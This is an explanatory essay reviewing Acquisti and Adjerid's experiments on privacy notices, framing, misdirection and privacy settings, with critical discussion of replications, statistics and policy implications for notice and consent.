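# Alessandro Acquisti and Idris Adjerid on framing, transparency and the limits of privacy notices

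## Notice and consent, and the assumption behind it

Notice and consent, sometimes called notice and choice, is the regulatory approach that lets a firm collect and use personal data once it has told people what it is doing and they have agreed. It assumes that a person who reads a clear privacy notice and is free to withhold information will disclose less when the risk is higher. In *Uninformed Consent*, Adjerid (2018) described the same idea as a belief among policy makers that transparency and choice help consumers make better privacy decisions.

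Alessandro Acquisti and Idris Adjerid have tested that belief in controlled experiments. Acquisti, a behavioural economist, was professor of information technology and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2015. Adjerid studies the economics of privacy using econometric methods and laboratory and field experiments. His Virginia Tech profile, *Idris Adjerid*, emphasises people's limited ability to make complex online privacy trade-offs in their own interest. The two researchers report their main sets of experiments in *Sleights of Privacy* (2013), which covers notices, and *Choice Architecture, Framing, and Cascaded Privacy Choices* (2019), which covers privacy settings.

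### How the approach took hold in the United States

Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, traces notice and consent to 1973, when a committee of the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare drew up principles for the government's new computerised records. The committee defined privacy as a person's control over the uses of information about him. Some of its principles let individuals find out what a record contained, correct it, and block new uses they had not consented to. Others required record-keepers to keep data reliable and guard against misuse. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, issued its own version for commercial websites. It asked for notice, choice, access and security, but dropped the duties concerning reliability and fixed purposes. In Susser's summary, a business could now do what it wanted with data as long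 as it told its users and they chose to proceed.

Notice and consent had practical attractions. The United States had no general data privacy law, so the FTC relied on its power to pursue unfair and deceptive practices. It is much easier to check whether a firm follows its own published policy than to decide which data practices are acceptable. Firms gained flexibility, because they often discover what data are worth only after collecting them. The approach also allowed for different preferences, since people who did not mind tracking could trade their data for a free service and others could, in theory, refuse. Other governments reasoned similarly. *Traditionalist Approach to Privacy* quotes a Canadian government view from the 1990s that notice and consent are the "core values" of any code on personal information.

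Two US government documents restated the case for notice and consent in 2012. The White House's *Plan to Protect Privacy in the Internet Age*, released in February, set out a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights whose first two principles were individual control and transparency. Companies delivering nearly 90 percent of online behavioural advertising, including Google and Microsoft, had committed to Do Not Track, a browser signal that let users refuse tracking. The FTC's *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change*, released in March, called for "clearer, shorter, and more standardized" privacy notices and for choices offered when consumers are deciding about their data. The agency had received more than 450 comments on its draft and reported wide support for the principles, including from industry. It also urged companies to speed up self-regulation while Congress considered a law.

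Neither document relied on notice alone. The FTC wanted limits on data collection and retention so that consumers would have basic protection without reading long notices, and the White House listed security and accountability among its principles. Evidence against notices therefore counts against only part of each proposal. But it was an important and lasting part, and some years later Adjerid and his co-authors still described US policy as relying predominantly on information and choice.

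### Two accounts of privacy decisions

Whether notices work depends on how people decide what to reveal. In *Beyond the Privacy Paradox*, Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti distinguish a "normative" account of these decisions from a behavioural one. On the normative account, consumers have stable privacy preferences and weigh the expected benefits of a choice against its potential harms. They should therefore disclose less when the objective risk rises, meaning that their data receive less protection, but disclose the same amount when only the wording or surroundings change and the benefits and risks do not.

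The behavioural account starts from doubt about whether people have such preferences. Acquisti (2010) pointed out that the harm from lost privacy is often hard to define, as when a stranger knows what you bought on Amazon yesterday. Even when the harm can be priced, its probability is hard to estimate. *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*, a 2015 review in *Science* by Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, developed this into a longer argument. People who are unsure of the consequences, and of their own wishes, look to their surroundings for cues, which a company that profits from disclosure can arrange. The cues differ from one context to the next, so the same person can be acutely worried about privacy in one place and oblivious to it in another.

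Cues can also mislead people about privacy risks. In an online experiment described in the review, people admitted to more embarrassing and even incriminating conduct on an amateurish site with the banner "How Bad R U" than on a formal-looking one, although other respondents had judged the formal site much safer.

Researchers tested the stability of preferences more directly in a field experiment at a shopping mall. They gave some shoppers a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous and others a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then offered everyone a swap. Both groups faced the same choice between an extra $2 and anonymity. Among shoppers who started with the anonymous card, 52.1 percent kept it, but only 9.7 percent of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one. A stable preference for privacy should not depend so heavily on which card a shopper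 received first.

The behavioural account is often linked to the "privacy paradox", the gap between the concern people express about privacy and what they then do. The gap is weaker evidence for that account than it appears, because a person can care about privacy in general and still find a particular disclosure worthwhile. Acquisti and colleagues reply that the gap persists even when the question and the behaviour match closely. For example, 48 percent of the social media users who were most concerned about strangers learning their sexual orientation had posted it publicly. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, attributes the gap to people's structural uncertainty about what will happen to their data, rather than to inconsistency. Randomised experiments avoid much of this dispute because they compare behaviour between groups and need no survey of attitudes.

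### From unread notices to readable ones

The older complaint about privacy notices is that people don't read them. According to Acquisti and colleagues, the overwhelming majority of internet users do not, and nearly half of the policies in one sample used language too difficult for most users. If US consumers did read the policies of the sites they visit, the time would be worth an estimated $781 billion a year. Cranor (2013), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, puts the time for one person at 244 hours a year, assuming she reads each site's policy just once. An unread policy may even mislead people. In one survey, 62 percent of respondents wrongly believed that if a site had a privacy policy, it could not share their information without permission.

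FTC staff had accepted much of this by December 2010. They found that the notice-and-choice model had led to "long, incomprehensible privacy policies that consumers typically do not read" (quoted in Cranor, 2013). The obvious remedy is to write shorter, plainer notices and put them where people will see them, which is roughly what the FTC's final report recommended.

Acquisti and Adjerid asked whether simplifying privacy notices would work. The notices in their experiments were short and clear, and participants saw them, so length and legal jargon could not explain a failure. In *Gone in 15 Seconds* (2013), Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte warned that simpler notices and more usable controls might still not improve people's decisions about sharing personal information.

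Some good evidence on the other side comes from Acquisti himself. In an experiment he published with Tsai, Egelman and Cranor in 2011, participants used a specially built search engine to find online merchants and bought either batteries or a sex toy with their own credit cards. When the engine listed only links and prices, most ignored the merchants' privacy policies and bought from the cheapest. When it also displayed easily accessible information about how well each merchant protected privacy, most paid about 5 percent more to buy from a more protective one.

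This is a success for transparency, and it involved real money. However, the conditions were favourable, because buyers could compare several merchants at the moment of purchase and easily see the price of extra privacy. Most privacy notices describe a single firm and give the reader nothing to compare it with. In *Privacy and Behavioral Economics*, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein (2022) recommend making trade-offs explicit in this way but concede that it may not always be possible.

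### Sensitive questions as a measure of disclosure

Most privacy experiments involve no purchase and measure disclosure by asking personal questions, such as whether the respondent has ever peeked at someone else's e-mail, and counting how many people answer or how many say yes. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, call this method almost ubiquitous in the experimental literature.

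Asking intrusive questions has a clear advantage over asking people how much they value privacy, because answering an intrusive question is itself an act of disclosure. With random assignment, two groups of reasonable size should have behaved about equally badly in the past, so if one group admits to more, its members were probably more willing to say so. Researchers can also ask a separate sample to rate the questions for intrusiveness beforehand. If a change in the survey's conditions affects answers to the intrusive questions more than answers to the bland ones, concern about privacy is a better explanation for the difference than boredom.

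A count of what people disclose cannot distinguish an honest "no" from a lie. It covers only what people knowingly reveal, whereas much commercial data comes from searches and purchases, which nobody experiences as answering a question. It also cannot show that anyone disclosed too much. Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that no objective standard exists for that, so they argue from patterns instead. If people reveal more because of something irrelevant to their risk, and do not hold back when the risk increases, they are probably not weighing risks and benefits well. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the experimenters being right about what is irrelevant.

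### The control paradox

Control is the "choice" half of notice and choice, and Brandimarte and colleagues suspected that it could backfire. They compare it to the seat belt, which saves fewer lives than engineers would expect because belted drivers tend to take more risks. To explain why, they distinguish between releasing information and what happens to it afterwards. A Facebook user can decide in detail who sees a post but has very little say over what friends or outside applications do with it. Harm comes mostly from that later use, and people who feel in charge of the release may give it too little thought.

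In the first of their three experiments, 132 students answered up to 40 questions for a campus networking site that was supposedly about to launch, and could skip any of them. One group read that the site would publish every profile, the other that it would publish a random half. The second group answered 61.5 percent of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 percent in the first. The second group had less control over publication, but its profiles were also less likely to be published, so a simple weighing of risk would have led it to disclose more.

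A rival explanation is that participants saw less point in filling in a profile that might never appear. To check for this, Brandimarte and colleagues compared how much the two groups wrote in answer to open-ended questions, and found no significant difference. In a sample of this size, that is some evidence against the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out. The larger gap on intrusive questions is stronger evidence for their interpretation.

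The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied whether the audience was students alone or students and faculty. When publication was uncertain, adding faculty made participants clearly less willing to answer intrusive questions. When publication was certain, adding faculty made less difference, as if the feeling of control had drawn attention away from who would be reading. The evidence for this smaller difference is thin. The interaction only just reaches conventional significance (F = 4.12, p < .05), and the paper calls the remaining difference under certain publication barely significant, reporting t(98) = 0.864 and p = .052. These values are inconsistent, because a t value that small would give a p of about 0.39. If adding faculty truly had no effect under certain publication, that would, if anything, support the paper's argument, but the error is a reason not to rely on the exact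 figures.

The third experiment comes closest to what regulators were recommending. The researchers asked 134 participants ten yes-or-no questions about stealing, lying, drugs and similar matters, and said they intended to publish the answers in a research bulletin. Under "implicit control", answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. For other participants, answers would not be published unless they ticked a box, either once for the whole survey or separately for each question. A fourth group had one box for its answers and further boxes for gender, age and country of birth, which make a person easier to identify.

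People with implicit control could already protect themselves by leaving questions blank, yet explicit control raised the measure of willingness to disclose by 0.25 with a single box and by 0.36 with a box for every question. According to a 2013 New York Times profile of Acquisti, reprinted by NDTV, only 15 percent of the group with the least control answered all ten questions, and people who were asked for consent were nearly twice as likely to do so. Everyone in the fourth group agreed to publish all three personal details, but they were no more guarded about the sensitive questions than the single-box group, whose demographic details the researchers had said they would not publish.

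Lower concern about privacy explains some of this, but not most. When Brandimarte and colleagues adjusted for participants' reported concern, the effects of explicit control shrank by between an eighth and a quarter. Trust could explain part of the rest, since participants might reasonably think that a researcher who asks permission is more careful with data than one who does not. Trust less easily explains why nobody in the fourth group withheld even their country of birth, but the groups were small, with 134 people spread over four conditions, and all three experiments recruited from a university campus.

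## Experiments on privacy notices: earlier protection and brief distractions

Idris Adjerid, Alessandro Acquisti, Laura Brandimarte and George Loewenstein presented *Sleights of Privacy* at a symposium on usable privacy and security in July 2013. The paper reported two experiments in which people read a short privacy notice and then decided how much to reveal in answer to personal questions. Each experiment changed something that did not affect the objective risk and so, on the normative account, should not have mattered. The first varied how the protection compared with an earlier level, and the second varied what happened between the notice and the questions.

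Adjerid also describes both experiments in *Uninformed Consent*, his 2013 doctoral dissertation, where he reports that a simple notice of weaker protection can reduce disclosure under some conditions. Participants could therefore understand notices like these and act on them. The experiments tested how easily that response could be weakened, and neither shows that notices never work.

### The same protection as an improvement or a decline

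The first experiment concerned reference dependence, the tendency to judge a thing partly by comparing it with a reference point. The idea is central to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of choice under risk, which also holds that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. The gift-card experiment at the shopping mall fits this pattern, since shoppers who started with anonymity were far more likely to end up with it.

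A simple formula shows how this would apply to a privacy notice. Let p be the protection a person has now and r the protection she had before. The protection then feels worth:

V = p + k(p − r) if protection has improved or stayed the same

V = p − λk(r − p) if protection has fallen

Here k measures how much the comparison matters, and λ is greater than 1 because losses weigh more than gains. A person who fits the normative account has k = 0 and cares only about p.

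Suppose, for illustration, that low, medium and high protection score 1, 2 and 3, with k = 0.5 and λ = 2. Someone who moves from low to medium protection values it at 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Someone who moves from high to medium values the same protection at 2 − 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as someone who has only ever had low protection values that. People can even value the more protective of two services less. Protection of 2.4 that has fallen from 3 is valued at 1.8, compared with 2.5 for protection of 2 that has risen from 1.

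Adjerid and colleagues made the same level of privacy protection look like either an improvement or a decline, and participants disclosed more when it looked like an improvement. In his dissertation, Adjerid calls the effect of the notices "predictably manipulated". Because people respond predictably to the direction of change, a firm can encourage disclosure by choosing what to compare its current policy with.

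In their *Science* review, Acquisti and colleagues note that a change in the surroundings, such as a new camera, is likely to trigger concern about privacy. If every change in protection had triggered the same degree of concern, improvements and declines would have had similar effects on disclosure.

The participants may not have been making a mistake. Most people have little idea what protection to expect from an online survey, so they can learn from an earlier notice. Someone who has just been promised encryption in one survey may reasonably think that a second survey without it is run carelessly. This would fit the uncertainty explanation of Cofone, who recommends regulation that prioritizes transparency. On that view, people need a better benchmark, such as the side-by-side comparison in the search-engine experiment.

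Researchers could separate the two explanations by first telling all participants what low, medium and high protection look like. The gap between the groups should then shrink if participants had been using the earlier notice as information, but remain if they simply dislike losing protection. For a regulator, the distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for identifying the problem, because under either explanation a firm that controls the comparison can change how much people disclose without changing how it treats their data.

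### A question between the notice and the decision

In the second experiment, students at Carnegie Mellon University evaluated professors and answered additional questions about cheating. According to the New York Times profile of Acquisti that NDTV reprinted, the researchers divided them into two sets of two groups. In the first set, they notified one group that only students would see the answers and the other that faculty would see them too. Students who expected faculty to read their answers were less forthcoming, so without a distraction the notice worked as regulators would hope.

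The second set received the same explanations and questionnaire, but after the explanation the researchers asked whether the students would like to sign up to receive information from a college network. This was a misdirection, meaning a short delay or unrelated task between a notice and the decision it should inform. The question had no bearing on who would read the answers, yet the two groups were now almost equally forthcoming. Adjerid's dissertation describes the effect of the notice as "entirely thwarted".

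The students could still state the rules in exit interviews, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. Acquisti told the newspaper that "you remember somewhere in your brain" but pay less attention. A person can correctly tell an interviewer who will see her responses without having thought about it while she was responding. The experiment is a problem for any rule that tests a notice by asking whether consumers understood it, because these students understood the notice and still behaved as though they had not read it.

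The notice also had a considerable advantage, because students can easily imagine what might follow if a professor reads their answers about cheating or their evaluation of him. Most commercial notices describe vaguer harms from organisations the reader has never heard of, so their effect is probably weaker to begin with. However, people with more at stake than these students might keep a warning in mind for longer.

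The gap may have closed because students who expected faculty readers disclosed more, or because those who expected only student readers disclosed less. The newspaper account gives no figures and does not say which group changed. Either way, the notice no longer led students to disclose less when the risk was greater. But only in the first case would the distraction have led people to expose more of themselves, which is the result that should worry a regulator.

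Besides distracting students, the sign-up question might have changed how much they trusted the exercise. An offer from a college network could make it feel routine or official, which an empty pause would not. The title of *Gone in 15 Seconds*, by Acquisti and colleagues, suggests how brief an interruption may be enough. They concluded that framing or misdirection might easily mute transparency and arbitrarily control its effect.

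Other research makes an attention-based explanation plausible. *The surprising power of a click requirement*, a study of how clicks and warnings affect disclosure, reviews evidence that reminding people about privacy when they make a decision can bring up dormant concerns and lead them to protect themselves more. One proposed reason is that people underestimate risks that don't easily come to mind. A misdirection would do the reverse by drawing attention away from the risk just before the decision.

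*Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, identified 41 papers on how the presentation of information and choices affects disclosure, and found that most of this work gave mixed and contradictory results. Several papers found that warnings reduce what people actually reveal. Most of those on visual cues found that the cues increase disclosure. But according to one, unintended disclosures could be prevented by reminding people who would see their posts, a reminder similar to the Carnegie Mellon notice without the interruption.

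The second experiment gives some support to the FTC's advice to offer choices at the moment of decision. It also shows that the timing may have to be exact, since the students read the notice in the same session as the questions and one intervening question was enough to weaken its effect. A social network that explains its practices when a user joins does so months before she posts most of her content. The experiment did not test a gap of that length, but there is little reason to expect a notice to become effective again over time.

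Firms also decide the order of screens, and they have legitimate reasons to put steps between a notice and a request for data, such as asking users to choose a language, enter a delivery address or subscribe to a newsletter. A regulator who wanted to forbid misdirection would have to distinguish these steps from ones a firm had added to weaken a warning, although both might affect users in the same way. Much of the distraction also comes from outside the site, such as a text message that arrives while someone is filling in a form.

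### What people expect to reveal and what they reveal

The first experiment did not show whether people know that comparisons influence them. In *Beyond the Privacy Paradox* (2018), Adjerid and colleagues compared what people say they would disclose (hypothetical choice) with what they disclose when asked for the information (actual choice).

*The paradox of wanting privacy but behaving as if it didn't matter* (Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti, 2018), a post for the London School of Economics, explains the method. Participants completed two surveys in succession. In the first, the researchers told a low-protection group that their answers would be linked to a personal email address, left unencrypted and shared with external parties. They told a high-protection group that their answers would be encrypted, and neither linked to an email address nor shared. A difference in disclosure between these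 groups would be a response to objective risk.

In the second survey everyone had medium protection, with no link to an email address but no encryption either. The objective risk was now the same for all, but one group had come down from high protection and the other up from low. A difference between the groups would be a response to relative risk, and on the normative account there should be none.

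Both objective and relative risk influenced people's decisions. Objective risk affected actual choices less than hypothetical ones, while relative risk affected actual choices more. People overestimated how much they would respond to the protection itself and underestimated how much they would respond to its difference from earlier protection. Adjerid and colleagues suggest that this explains at least part of the privacy paradox.

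Habit cannot explain the effect of relative risk in the two-survey design. If participants had simply carried on as they began, those who started with high protection would have kept disclosing more in the second survey, which would work against the effect. Dropout, however, could create a false effect. If the most cautious people in the low-protection group quit after reading that the researchers would share their answers, those who remained would be unusually willing to disclose and would seem to be responding to improved protection. Any study of this kind needs to compare how many people dropped out of each group.

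The comparison in the second survey can show that people whose protection rose from low behave differently from people whose protection fell from high, but it cannot show that a decline weighs more than an improvement, as the theory claims (λ in the formula). To test that, researchers need another group with medium protection both times.

According to the *Science* review, asking people directly about privacy draws their attention to it, so they give it more weight in their answers. This could explain why hypothetical questions make people look more responsive to objective risk. In one study the review describes, students in Singapore and the United States made hypothetical choices between websites with different prices and protections. The researchers inferred that the students valued protection against errors, improper access and secondary use at between $30.49 and $44.62. Yet in the gift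 card study, few of the shoppers who began with the trackable card would give up $2 for anonymity. The amounts are not directly comparable because the two studies concerned different kinds of protection, but only the first made privacy the explicit subject.

This matters for policy because regulators and companies often ask consumers what they would do. If a survey shows that people would avoid a service with weak protection, the 2018 results suggest that fewer will avoid it in practice. Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti add that a company competing on strong privacy may find that assurances alone have limited effect on behaviour. They also say that a company that profits from disclosure may gain by calling its terms "more protective" than something else, though this advantage might be short-lived.

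Summaries of this research sometimes slightly overstate the published finding. The National Academies' *Privacy Research and Best Practices* (2016), a report on a workshop for the US intelligence community, says that perceived changes in risk can affect behaviour more profoundly than objective differences. The 2018 abstract claims only that each effect changes between hypothetical and actual choice, and an effect can grow and still be the smaller of the two. At the same workshop, Adjerid noted the large body of evidence that people make poor privacy decisions, but said that they do not always do so.

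### A replication in Germany

The 2018 findings did not hold up well when another team repeated the study. In *Objective versus Relative Risk in Privacy Decision Making*, Hermes, Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments with German students. The original participants were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

| | Original study (2018) | German replication (2020) |
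|---|---|---|
| Objective risk, hypothetical choice | Stronger effect | Effect |
| Objective risk, actual choice | Weaker effect | No effect found |
| Relative risk, hypothetical choice | Weaker effect | Effect |
| Relative risk, actual choice | Stronger effect | No effect found |

The replication confirmed that objective differences in protection influence what people say they would do. It did not find an effect of relative risk on what people actually disclosed, the result that mattered most for the behavioural account.

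Hermes and colleagues attribute the difference to their sample. They argue that people have become more protective of their privacy since the original study and that German students are more sensitive about it than American Mechanical Turk workers. These participants may have been unwilling to give their true answers once the disclosure was real. If so, the effects might exist in actual choices but not show up in an experiment.

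This explanation is possible but hard to test as it stands, because it treats missing effects as compatible with real ones. The two samples differed in country, occupation and year of participation as well as in sensitivity. People who care a great deal about privacy also have more reason than others to notice whether a researcher will share their answers, so on the face of it they should respond more strongly to objective risk.

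The explanation works better if the students disclosed so little under every condition that a weak notice could hardly reduce it further. Even then, better protection could still have raised disclosure. Hermes and colleagues recommend studying how a person's general disposition toward privacy alters these effects, which would test the explanation more fairly. If they are right, the less sensitive students in a German sample should behave more like the Americans.

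Disbelief could produce the same pattern. In a hypothetical question, participants accept the stated terms because they have nothing else to go on. In a real survey, a student may doubt that researchers would attach her email address to sensitive answers and pass them to outsiders, particularly in Germany, where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since May 2018. If the students did not believe the notices, differences between the notices would affect their hypothetical answers but not their real ones. Asking participants afterwards whether they had believed the notices would help to settle this.

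The notices may also have alarmed everyone. The *Science* review describes research in which credible assurances of confidentiality, given with sensitive questions, often led people to disclose less because the assurances raised concerns that would otherwise have stayed dormant. Even a reassuring notice might have this effect on privacy-conscious students, and the difference between a better and a worse notice would then matter less.

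The simplest possibility is that the original effect on actual choice was smaller than it looked, or partly due to chance. Similar failures are common in related research. In *Privacy calculus, privacy paradox, and context collapse*, Masur and Ranzini closely repeated three well-known studies of privacy on social network sites. Only 32.5 percent of the original effects replicated exactly, although 67.5 percent were statistically significant and in the original direction. A replication can also miss a modest effect, because people's answers to sensitive questions vary widely for reasons unrelated to any notice.

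Whatever the cause, the German results do little to support notice and consent. They weaken the claim that comparisons with earlier protection drive real disclosure, but objective risk had no detectable effect on real disclosure either. If people adjusted to the level of protection described in a notice, they should have disclosed less when protection was low. Even if the students disbelieved the notices or were too guarded to respond to them, the notices did not help them distinguish a safer request from a riskier one.

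Hermes and colleagues repeated the 2018 study, so their results are relevant to the first of the 2013 experiments but do not test the second. The evidence that a brief misdirection can cancel a notice's effect still comes mainly from students at one American university.

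## Experiments on privacy settings: how one choice affects the next

Participants in the notice experiments had no say in who would see their answers, but many services give users some say. A social network, for example, lets a new member choose who can see her profile before she decides what to put in it. In *Choice Architecture, Framing, and Cascaded Privacy Choices*, Adjerid, Acquisti and George Loewenstein call such decisions "cascaded", with an upstream choice of settings followed by a downstream choice of what to reveal. The member's privacy depends on both, since she exposes little if her profile is public but contains nothing sensitive, or if it is frank but only two friends can open it.

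The service controls the choice architecture, meaning how choices are presented, including labels, defaults, order and number of clicks. If that design steers people toward a wider audience, they might make up for it by revealing less. Economists call this kind of adjustment risk compensation, a term also used for the idea that seat belts make drivers less careful. Because a design that looks harmful might therefore do little harm overall, the researchers measured both the settings people chose and how much they revealed.

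### Three ways of presenting settings

In his dissertation, Adjerid reports that the label on the settings, the mix of more and less relevant settings, and the presentation of the choice as one to reject each significantly influenced whether participants chose protective settings. The abstract of the 2019 paper also reports that its manipulations significantly changed the settings people chose. It describes them as "common in privacy contexts" but does not list them.

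People can infer from a label what a choice is about. Suppose the same list of audiences appeared under "Privacy settings" on one site and "Account preferences" on another. Only the first heading would remind users that the choice affects their privacy. The researchers cite a 2004 experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Players cooperated much more often when the experimenters called it the Community Game than when they called it the Wall Street Game, although the payoffs were the same.

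Mixing settings of high and low relevance could affect users' choices by drawing attention away from the important ones. A user who has to choose a colour scheme, a language and an e-mail format may give less thought to the one setting that determines who can read her answers. She might also assume from the trivial items that the whole page is routine. This resembles the misdirection in *Sleights of Privacy*, except that the distraction appears beside the important decision instead of before it.

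Eldar Shafir proposed in 1993 that people give more weight to an option's advantages when choosing and to its drawbacks when rejecting. If so, a user deciding which audiences to allow would think about why she might want to share, while one deciding which to prohibit would think about what could go wrong. Consistent with this, *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information* lists a related experiment by Samat and Acquisti (2017) in which participants were significantly less likely to share personal information when a notice used a "prohibit" frame than when it used an "allow" frame.

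Experiments on wording can easily measure the effect of a default as well. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, point out that opting in and opting out differ both in whether the option is worded positively or negatively and in what happens to a person who does nothing. They describe an insurance decision worth hundreds of dollars in which 20 percent of people participated when they had to opt in and 75 percent when they had to opt out, a gap that wording alone cannot explain.

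Lai and Hui (2006), also listed in the review, came closer to isolating the effect of presentation. They compared an unticked box worded as a choice with a ticked box worded as a rejection. Someone who ignored either box stayed out, but participation tended to be higher with the box worded as a choice. The experiment therefore separates the effect of presentation from that of the default outcome, but it can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the tick because both changed together.

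The review's meta-analysis of 54 papers gives a rough idea of how large such effects usually are. Nudges changed disclosure by an average of 0.32 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which by a standard conversion would raise the share of people choosing an option from 40 percent to about 54 percent. Effects differed considerably between studies, and 89 percent of the variation in results reflected real differences rather than chance. Nudges meant to increase disclosure worked better than those meant to reduce it, which favours firms that want more data. These figures concern disclosure, not the choice of settings, and the review does not include the 2019 experiments.

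### Whether people compensate when they disclose

Adjerid, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that framing changed the settings participants chose, but they found no evidence that participants compensated by changing how much they then disclosed.

The comparison has to be between people randomly assigned to different frames, because people who choose a wide audience differ in other ways from people who choose a narrow one. For example, someone who worries about privacy may both restrict her audience and say little. Comparing people by the audience they chose would then make it look as if restricting the audience caused them to say less.

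Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 percent of participants choose the wide audience under the original frame and 70 percent of those people answer a sensitive question. Then 28 percent of all participants reveal the answer to a wide audience (0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28). If a new frame raises the share choosing the wide audience to 55 percent, the disclosure rate in that group would have to fall from 70 to about 51 percent to keep the total at 28 percent (0.55 × 0.51 ≈ 0.28).

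| Invented case | Choose wide audience | Disclose, among those people | Wide exposure, among everyone | Disclose to any audience, among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 40% | 70% | 28% | 70% |
| New frame, no adjustment | 55% | 70% | 38.5% | 70% |
| New frame, about half offset | 55% | 60% | 33% | about 65% |
| New frame, fully offset | 55% | 51% | 28% | about 60% |

The last column assumes that people who choose the narrow audience also disclose at a rate of 70 percent, whichever frame they see. The example also treats disclosure to the narrow audience as harmless and every other disclosure as equally harmful, neither of which is quite true in practice. A person might answer nine questions as before and withhold only the answer that could lose her a job, which would reduce her risk considerably but barely change the average.

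The fall from 70 to 51 percent makes a full offset look easier than it is. Most people in the wide-audience group would have chosen that setting under either frame, so they have no new reason to hold back. If their behaviour stays the same, they alone account for the original 28 percent. For a full offset, the other 15 percent of participants, who chose the wide audience because of the new frame, would have to answer no sensitive questions. That would be surprising from people who had just accepted a wide audience, so the claim that caution will completely undo a bad setting looks weak even without data.

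Partial compensation is more plausible but harder to detect. In the example, if the people who moved cut their disclosure rate in half, they would undo half of the extra exposure. But because they are only 15 percent of the sample, average disclosure would fall by about 5 percentage points. Suppose researchers asked 300 people under each frame one question and found identical disclosure rates of 70 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 7 points in either direction, which would rule out a full offset (a fall of more than 10 points) but not a half offset. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 5-point fall, they would need about 1,250 people under each frame. Asking each person several questions would help, but less than recruiting more people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

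A failure to detect compensation does not prove that none occurred. The abstract of *Choice Architecture, Framing, and Cascaded Privacy Choices* first says that the researchers "do not find evidence" of mitigation, then makes the stronger claim that disclosure rates "do not adjust or change". A difference that is not statistically significant supports only the first statement. How close the result comes to supporting the second depends on the confidence interval, particularly on whether it excludes an adjustment large enough to matter.

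Earlier steps can affect later disclosure in some circumstances. According to the review of privacy nudges, Preibusch, Krol and Beresford (2013) found that making some form fields mandatory reduced disclosure in the optional ones. Knijnenburg and Kobsa (2013) found that requesting an item first increased disclosure of that item but decreased disclosure of items requested later.

A small experiment closer to the 2019 design also found some adjustment. For a master's thesis, *The impact of Cookie Consent Notices on user's privacy concerns*, Bellentani (2020) paid 320 Mechanical Turk workers one dollar each to respond to a cookie notice and then answer ten personal questions. The notices had either every box ticked in advance or none, and some also had a single button for accepting or rejecting everything. Participants could choose whether to allow each answer to be published. People who saw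 ticked boxes and no "reject all" button became less willing to share afterwards.

This is weak evidence against the 2019 finding. The ticked boxes had an effect only in combination with a missing button or an intrusive question, and a result that depends on particular combinations needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The manipulation was also much more obvious than in the 2019 study. Users can learn something about a site from a notice that is tedious to refuse, but not from a quiet change of label. Bellentani suggests that such notices may erode trust, so people may hold back because a site has annoyed them rather than because they have calculated who will see their answers.

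Bellentani also reports that users who acted to protect their privacy at the cookie notice then disclosed more intrusive information. This resembles the seat-belt effect. However, the comparison was not randomized, because users chose for themselves whether to reject cookies.

If the 2019 result is right, a design that leads people to choose narrower audiences should do some good, because they will not cancel the benefit by revealing more. This is compatible with the control paradox, the finding by Brandimarte and colleagues that people were readier to disclose when they felt in control. Participants under both frames had a choice of settings, so any extra confidence from having that choice would raise disclosure in both groups and largely disappear from the comparison.

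### Awareness, learning and real services

Random assignment lets the researchers conclude that the frames caused the differences in settings. They also report that frames often influenced people without their being aware of it. A user who does not notice an influence cannot correct for it or complain about it. This lack of awareness is not very surprising, though, since a person who sees only one version of a page cannot know what she would have chosen on another.

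Being unaware of the frame does not by itself explain why people failed to compensate. A user may not realize that a label affected her but still know that she chose a public audience, which is all she needs to know to be careful. If she then discloses as freely as before, either the audience matters little to her or she is no longer thinking about it. The second explanation is credible because the Carnegie Mellon students who could state the rules about faculty readers did not act on them.

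Telling people about a frame might not remove its effect either. Zimmermann and Renaud (2020), in *The Nudge Puzzle*, tested nudges toward secure choices and found that making a nudge more transparent by adding information did not necessarily weaken it. Their participants had little reason to resist, since the nudges encouraged choices that were good for them. People might react differently if they learned that a company had arranged a page to get more of their data.

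A single experimental session also doesn't show what happens with repeated use. In a follow-up, Zimmermann and Renaud found that the effects of their nudges did not last. The effect of a frame could fade just as quickly and still have lasting consequences, because the service saves the setting and someone who picks a public profile may keep it for years.

Years of use also give people chances to learn. A comment from an unexpected reader can lead a user to change her audience, delete a post or become more guarded, and nothing like that happens during a short survey. The stakes also differ, because friends, employers and former partners may read a social network profile, and posting there brings attention and company that answering a researcher's questions does not. Users also have a history with the firm, so those who trust it may accept the settings it suggests, while those who distrust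 it may look for the strictest ones, however they are labeled. These differences could make framing effects larger or smaller outside the laboratory.

### Whether a changed setting is a worse one

Choosing a wider audience because of a frame is not necessarily a mistake. The person may enjoy being read, or the narrower setting may have been too cautious for her. The researchers say only that the influence of frames "may be destructive".

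In the invented example, at least 15 percent of people would choose differently depending on the frame. If the consequences are identical and each of these people has a settled preference, each must choose the wrong setting under one of the frames. But nobody can tell from the figures which frame that is, because they would be the same if the original frame had frightened people into hiding things they would happily have shared. The people most easily swayed by the frame may also be those who care least, and if so, each of them loses little.

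Still, some frames arguably reveal what people want better than others. A heading that correctly tells users they are deciding about privacy gives them relevant information that a vague heading does not. When the two lead to different choices, it is reasonable to trust the informed choices more. The same argument applies to burying an important setting among trivial ones. It is weaker for the difference between asking users to choose an option and asking them to reject one, because both wordings can be accurate and neither is obviously neutral.

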